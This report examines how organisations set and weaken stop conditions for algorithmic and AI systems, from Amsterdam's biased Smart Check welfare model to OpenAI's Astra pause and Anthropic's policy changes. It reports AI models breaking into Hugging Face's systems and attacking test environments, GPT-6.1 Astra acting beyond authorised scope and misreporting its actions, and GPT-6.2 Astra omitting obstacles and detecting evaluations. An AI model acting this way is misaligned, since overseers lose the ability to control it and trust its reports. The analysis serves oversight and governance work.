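The city decided that Smart Check would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of every group. It chose this measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model show how much depended on the choice:

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
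|---|---|---|
| What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of the group does it flag wrongly? (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those who need no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those it flags, what share does it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse in the first three rows and better in the last. If groups differ in the share of their applications that need investigating, a model that makes mistakes generally can't equalise all four figures. An organisation therefore has to choose both its measure of fairness and its thresholds before it sees the results.

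The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

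The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each training case counted. Among applications that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to the rest, and they did the reverse among applications that didn't deserve it. After retraining, the gap by nationality almost disappeared. The gap between men and women remained, and a gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In the city's internal tests, the retrained model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

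The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, asked the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Officials removed age and some other factors from the model and continued.

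### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check, this time with real consequences. The bias returned, mostly in the opposite direction:

| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, on earlier applications | Almost no difference | Men |
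| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse also found that the model led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and that its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'. The cut-off of 0.56 may be part of the reason. The city had trained the model on data in which most cases deserved investigation, so it probably scored ordinary applicants too high. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse found the reversed bias harder to explain.

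By contrast, the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse's figures deserve more weight because it published its data and code. The disagreement was hard to avoid, though, because according to Lighthouse the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. Leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have given the city a fair comparison from the same months.

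The pilot was also too small to settle the question of bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 people, an invented rate of 5 per cent. If it wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, that would mean 44 women and 36 men, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even if the true rates were equal, the city would have needed roughly 15,000 applications to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model wrongly flagged women at most 20 per cent more often than men. At the pilot's pace, that would have taken more than two years, while the project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another 12 months.

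### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. Smart Check had to prevent unintended discrimination, and according to openresearch.amsterdam the city could not be certain that it would. The council agreed to end the project in April 2024.

The stop condition was only partly set in advance. The team knew during development that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, but the city does not seem to have decided how large a difference it would tolerate or how sure it had to be. In a report on algorithms in general, the city's auditors urged its executive to discuss with the city council how much certainty to aim for when ruling out bias. The executive replied in October 2023, after the pilot, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport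 Algoritmen* (2023). It promised proposals in the first half of 2024, but Groot Wassink had to decide before then.

No model could have given him certainty. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says it is almost impossible to prevent algorithmic discrimination completely, partly because people can only establish it after it has happened. Requiring certainty therefore amounts to a ban. A ban may have been right. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it illegitimate to judge people on such predictions, however well the model performed. But the city could have acted on that argument in 2019, without a pilot.

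The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but warned that the total was uncertain because its own staff had done most of the work. It also gave up a projected €2.4 million in yearly savings, though Lighthouse's results suggest that the model would not have achieved them.

Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose past decisions had shown bias against women and Dutch nationals. For this reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called stopping "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Members of the Participation Council knew that the old process discriminated too, but saw no reason to add a model to it. Both sides had a point, and a better stop condition would have addressed both concerns by setting the largest acceptable gap between groups, the number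 of applications needed to measure it, and what the city would do about caseworkers' bias if the model failed.

### Amazon's recruitment tool

In an earlier case, Amazon stopped a system without anyone outside the company knowing. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had started work in 2014 on software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The developers trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the software marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and CVs from graduates of two women's colleges.

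Amazon changed the software to treat those terms neutrally, but couldn't be sure that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The software also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, after executives lost hope in the project. Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that Amazon had decided beforehand what would end the project, and the team continued for about two years after the bias was discovered. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but people familiar with the project told Reuters that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

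Amazon's and Amsterdam's repairs have the same weakness. In each case, developers removed the bias they had measured, but the model could still be biased in ways they hadn't measured.

### Systems that launched first

Rotterdam had a welfare-fraud model too, built by the consultancy Accenture, and used it on real welfare recipients. The city told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The journalists found bias against groups including women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers, and Rotterdam no longer uses the model. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified such biases before launch by looking critically at the model's categories and the history of the welfare system behind them.

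New York City launched a business chatbot in October 2023 to answer questions about local rules, without stating how accurate it had to be. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was giving illegal advice, such as that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city kept it online and strengthened the warning to users. In early 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down.

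A lawyer checking the chatbot's answers to 100 questions would probably have found the problem in an afternoon. But the city had set no threshold of wrong answers that would oblige it to switch the chatbot off, so it could treat each one as a fault to correct. Amsterdam's pilot also affected real applicants, but it ended after about 1,600 of them.

Research on abandoned systems suggests that outside pressure often matters as much as testing. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) analyses 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. It describes a common process in six phases: someone discovers a harm, works out its cause and publicises it; the organisation and its critics argue; the organisation decides; and the system is dismantled. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 automated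 systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. Frequent reasons included doubts about whether a system worked, legal challenges, and criticism from journalists and campaigners.

In a process like this, the decision comes late. A stop condition is meant to bring it about earlier, prompted by the organisation's own test rather than by a journalist. Smart Check came closest to this, although the threat of public criticism also played a part. Groot Wassink later said that he would have struggled to justify a pilot with a heavily biased algorithm, and that other parties would have been right to attack him for it.

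### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI had a written threshold before it slowed work on its model Astra. Its Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for hacking, which closely matches Tier 3 in its newer framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

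Because uncertainty was enough to trigger the rule, OpenAI had to act three and a half weeks before it finished its tests.

The company did more than the rule on Astra required. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the preliminary findings on Astra and to an incident in July in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current framework. The slowdown therefore resulted partly from a threshold and partly from a decision made after the July incident.

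OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pause but gave no figure for the cost. One continuing expense is monitoring, which OpenAI estimated at about 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause.

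The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In tests of attempts to misuse it for hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in tests modelled on the July incident, while Sol did so 56 per cent of the time with its usual safeguards off.

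These are large improvements, but OpenAI gave no pass mark for them. A reader can't tell whether 85 per cent would have delayed the release, or what evidence had allowed the large run to restart. The result of no attacks also means little without the number of tests. As well as refusals, OpenAI used monitoring that can stop a task, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

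### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was expected to be much better than its predecessor, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release Astra because the model had fallen short of safety standards in internal tests, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

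Kanchwala (2026) reports in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other tested how it reported its actions. The two failures are worse together. If an assistant admits to sending an email nobody asked for, the user can apologise to the recipient, but if it leaves the email out of its report, the user may never find out. A model that works alone for longer also has more chances to overstep, and its user depends more on its report.

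CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That wording implies that a standard existed before the decision, but outsiders did not know what it was. The stated reason was how the model behaved, rather than any of the hacking, biological or other capability thresholds in the company's framework. This makes the case closer to the council's limit on missed claims than to the August pause.

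Outside experts mostly approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected several responses the next day. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker's refusal to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

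Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the cancellation but argued that such decisions should not depend on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the cause of the failures, so developers need evidence from other tests. Amsterdam ran into this problem when it tried its reweighted model on new applicants.

### What GPT-6.2 Astra had to show

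OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex.

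Failing to mention a missing file is a lapse in honest reporting, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse. OpenAI cancelled that model but released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had also slipped in this area. The two decisions may be consistent, since GPT-6.2 Astra's lapses may have been smaller or less harmful, its behaviour had improved in other respects, and OpenAI had a partial remedy. But OpenAI can't have been following a rule that any decline from the previous model stops a release. Without knowing the actual rule, outsiders can't check whether the company applied the same standard to both models.

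In November, Mowshowitz quoted passages from GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, a document on the model's tests and risks. They report that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. A model that detects a test may behave better in it than in real use, so the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for its predecessor.

OpenAI's losses from the cancellation are unknown. Its customers waited about a month longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra, a short time compared with Amsterdam's four years of work, and the company could use what it had learned in the next model. A developer with a steady series of models can drop one more easily than a council with a single project and a signed contract.

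### The cases nobody hears about

Most organisations never announce the AI projects they cancel, so the known cases are a poor sample. Amazon's tool became public because people who knew about it talked to a reporter. In FedScoop's account, no US federal agency named a system it had stopped because of a test result.

Even Amsterdam's openness was partly luck. In earlier investigations, Lighthouse Reports had spent months or years trying to obtain such material. Amsterdam handed it over at once, and Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city was then confident it had built a fair system. Officials might have been less open if the bad results had come first. In Rotterdam, reporters received key information by accident, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023).

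Cases that were never made public probably differ from the known ones. A manager who rejects a proposal after reading it for an hour has nothing to announce, so the public examples over-represent projects that stopped late, after people had spent a lot of money. This may make stopping look more expensive than it usually is. Cases in which a test went badly and the organisation launched anyway are also likely to stay hidden, which could make stop conditions look more reliable than they are. Because of these gaps, the public record can't be used to calculate how often stop conditions work.

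Public registers could fill part of the gap, but Smart Check's entry shows how little they may reveal. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as "out of use" but leaves out the pilot's results. The advantages it lists still include more equal treatment of different groups and better judgement than the staff's. An official in another city who found only that page could reasonably conclude that the model had worked.

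## Who can stop a release, and how are thresholds weakened?

Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs could end the Smart Check pilot because he was in charge of it, while the data scientists who measured the bias could only report it. Many organisations divide the work this way, so whether a stop condition is enforced depends on who supplies the evidence, who can veto a launch and who can override the decision.

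| Who reviews the launch | Who supplies the evidence | Who can veto it | Who can override the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product owner, such as the council's project manager | The owner's team and the provider | The owner | The owner's manager |
| Risk committee, as at OpenAI | The company's testers, sometimes with outside help | The chief executive, but not the committee | The board |
| Independent reviewer, as in US federal agencies | The project team | The official who accepts the risk, but not the reviewer | The chief AI officer can waive the review itself |
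| Board, as at Anthropic when the case for a launch depends heavily on rivals' models | The company's experts and internal reviewers | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nobody else in the company |
| Regulator, as under the GDPR | The organisation that wants to use the data | The data protection authority | A court |

A product owner decides quickly and usually knows the system best. But the council's project manager chose the provider, announced the launch date and would have to explain a cancellation, so the council should not leave the 1 per cent limit to that manager alone.

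OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, reviews test results and safeguards. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. Either can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

The group also depends on the people who run the tests, whose status at OpenAI is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

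At Anthropic, internal experts draft each Risk Report and separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide, and normally inform the board and the trust afterwards. The officer's duties conflict to some extent, because the officer approves launches, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. Staff can instead report violations to another executive, and can take complaints about the officer to a board member.

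A regulator is more independent than any of these but has the least first-hand knowledge. Under the GDPR, it usually hears about a risky project in advance only if the organisation itself rates the project's residual risk as high.

The analyst who ran the trial could report to someone outside the project, such as the council's head of legal services. That person could veto the launch if the results met a written stop condition. Only the council's chief executive could override the veto, and would have to publish the reasons. If the veto weren't tied to written conditions, that person might use it too often, because people would blame them for an eviction but probably not for the £4,000 of staff time that each week of delay costs.

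The council also needs a rule for unclear evidence. OpenAI adopted one for its own research in August 2026. Its monitoring alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A release review has more time, but it can also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

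### How much authority staff have

Figures for how many responsible-AI staff can block a launch are hard to find. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published up to August 2025. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and the work had become more routine, but that practitioners often still lacked the training, expertise and organisational support to do it well.

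Most of this evidence is self-reported. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, while 28 studies used surveys and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80 per cent of the studies included participants from the United States, and nine included participants from Asia. Researchers can learn from interviews how staff lose an argument about a launch, but not how often this happens.

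*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that about 80 per cent of surveyed product managers working with generative AI had adopted at least one responsible-AI practice. The most common were considering and protecting data privacy (46.9 per cent), taking training (42.6 per cent) and asking about the limits of data or models (38.3 per cent). In interviews, managers described smaller steps, such as a gut check of a model's output, which tended not to slow the product down and did not need approval from senior managers. Stopping a launch slows the product down and usually needs that approval, so the 80 per cent figure is weak evidence about who could stop one.

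A more useful survey would ask people how often they had objected to a launch in the past year and what happened next. If 200 people had made 60 objections and their employers had delayed three launches, that would be better evidence of how much authority they had than their attendance at a training course. The survey would still miss objections that people thought pointless to raise.

### Ways around a stop condition

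An organisation can avoid a stop condition without openly breaking it, for example by reclassifying the use or the danger. US agencies reclassified 110 uses they had first presumed to be high-impact. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, which includes the manipulation of political views, from its Preparedness Framework. It argued that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. It kept other rules on political manipulation, but a persuasion test result could no longer hold back a model under the framework.

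A waiver at least records that the requirement still exists, but it may be renewed indefinitely. If the council waives its bias test for three months and renews the waiver four times, the assistant runs for 15 months without the test. US agencies have rarely needed waivers so far.

Calling a launch a pilot can also bring it under looser rules. Clear documented cases are hard to find because a team that does this has little reason to record its motive. Outsiders can look for warning signs, such as a pilot that has no end date or already covers every customer.

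A team can also retest a system until it passes by luck. Even an honest retest can mislead if it uses old cases, as Amsterdam's did.

Tests that underestimate a model's abilities can also weaken a threshold, and they are hard to detect. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that some tests of dangerous abilities had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk that the tests had seriously underestimated the model's abilities to be low, and began tracking such gaps.

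This kind of omission can change a verdict. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 20 per cent of attempts, and the threshold is 50 per cent. The model is well below the threshold with one attempt per task, but with ten independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. An attacker can usually try ten times, so the higher figure is the relevant one. OpenAI's framework deals with this by having testers use the model's strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses.

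Less testing time can have the same effect as easier tests. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's April 2025 update followed reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

An organisation can also rewrite the threshold itself. OpenAI and Anthropic made the two best-known revisions of this kind.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, announced that the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework allows this only after OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival did, and sets three more conditions:

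- OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasoned that a dangerous release by a rival would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that risk. OpenAI included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

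The clause drew criticism at the time, and Fortune (2025) asked for comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. One objection is that the least careful company sets the minimum standard for the others.

The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent that, but it depends on an assumption about attackers. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 60 of every 100 attackers, and OpenAI weakens its own so that they stop 61 instead of 99. If every attacker who gets past OpenAI's safeguards could also get past the rival's, 40 succeed both before and after the change, and OpenAI has added no risk. But if the two sets of safeguards fail independently and attackers try both, the number who succeed rises from about 41 to about 63.

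OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and outsiders can't easily check it. They can at least see whether the company has acknowledged a change.

In August 2026, when Astra might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI applied its existing framework and paused. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI had expected in 2025 to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

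### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The promise always had an exception, which GovAI traces from a narrow clause about an "extreme emergency" to a broader one in the second version. The broader clause said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic therefore had a clause about rivals before OpenAI did, although it was in a footnote and many readers took the promise to be binding.

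On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. It kept its existing protections but no longer promised to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic gave several reasons besides the argument that a careful company would fall behind if it stopped alone:

- Tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.
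- Governments had acted slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements. A RAND report described the strictest level as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. GovAI adds, as another justification, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

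Critics mainly accused Anthropic of breaking trust. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped giving weight to any laboratory's promises. GovAI was less alarmed because it had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But it thought the change made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and that disclosing high risk in a report would not prompt the same reaction as a pause. It also suggested commitments that Anthropic could easily have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval for models above a certain capability.

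By 10 February, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, the company's new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. However, Anthropic had already chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it had done some of what the old threshold would have required.

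Ambiguous tests are a good reason to define a threshold better, or to add safeguards when a model might have crossed it, as Anthropic had been doing. But they don't justify dropping the company's promise to pause when it knows the risk is too high. The argument for dropping that promise is based on competition, and Firstpost quotes Anthropic citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

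### Learning from evidence or yielding to competition

Suppose the council raises its limit on missed urgent claims from 1 to 2 per cent. If it did so because a follow-up study found that staff now discover most missed claims within two days, the change would reflect new evidence that each miss does less harm. Raising the limit because the neighbouring council had already launched would have no such basis, since that launch does not reduce the harm to claimants whose claims are missed.

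An outsider can look for evidence that predates the change and would have justified it even if no system had been near the limit. Timing matters as well, along with whether the organisation applied the old rule to the system it was then testing. Evidence should sometimes lead to stricter rules, so a series of changes that only loosen them is suspicious. These questions give mixed answers for the revisions so far:

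| Change | Reason given | Timing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months instead of three, October 2024 | Frequent tests were rushed | After a round of tests finished three days late | Mostly learning, though convenient |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals, April 2025 | A rival could raise the risk for everyone | Before any OpenAI model reached the Critical level | A plan to yield under conditions |
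| Anthropic excludes more kinds of dishonest insider from a security standard, May 2025 | Described as a minor revision | The month it put the safeguards into effect | Unclear, but the timing is a warning sign |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Ambiguous tests, competition and weak regulation | Two weeks after it struggled to rule out a threshold | Both |
| OpenAI rewrites its framework, August 2026 | Models are approaching or reaching its highest level | During a pause under the old rules | Learning, if the new rules are at least as strict |

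Relaxing a rule because of competition can be defensible if stopping would only put a more reckless developer in the lead. But the company should then admit that its model is as dangerous as before and state what would make it restore the rule. Anthropic does some of this. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when rivals add to them, and to match its competitors if they all contain their own risks. It will also make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, although it will not necessarily delay a launch to do so.

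### Remedies

Publishing thresholds with their dates lets people detect changes. Anthropic's website lists the versions of its policy by date, so anyone can compare the statement of 10 February with the policy of 24 February. By July 2026 there had been nine versions, five of them that year. But Anthropic promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, which may leave outsiders no time to object. The council could require 30 days' notice of any change and judge a system already in testing by the old limit.

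Recording overrides makes it harder for leaders to ignore advice quietly. OpenAI documents its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the group's recommendations. But its framework does not commit the company to publishing how often leaders overrule the group. Publishing a yearly count would help and need not reveal any secrets, although a count of zero could mean either that leaders accept the group's advice or that the group has learned to recommend whatever they want.

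Outside testers are most useful if they report before the decision. Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 its trust has been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. But the reviewers receive a Risk Report at about the same time as the board, after executives have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. They can therefore expose a bad decision but will often be too late to prevent it. The council could ask an analyst from another council to run the trial and send the results to the release review and the auditors on the same day.

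If other safeguards fail, an employee may be the only person who can tell the public. California's law on advanced models protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks (Governor of California, 2025). Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports and promises protection from retaliation. These protections work better when thresholds are precise, because an employee can more easily prove that the company broke them.

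None of these measures removes the pressure from competitors, which is the main argument for standards set by the state. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for such standards. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
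- Companies would report more safety incidents and have verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

The first proposal would address Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, at least among companies that California can regulate. Testing during training would also give outsiders evidence before a launch. The shutdown power needs a definition of "emergency" and someone with the expertise to recognise one within hours. The cap would be the hardest to write because it needs a measure of how much AI is speeding up its own development, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to show even whether the rate had doubled.

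California has already passed two laws that could support the plan. One creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other sets up a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The recommendations themselves are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

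Governments also change their minds under pressure. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order that led to the recommendations revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The EU had to pass a law to postpone its high-risk rules, whereas Anthropic's board can approve a new policy that takes effect the day the company publishes it.
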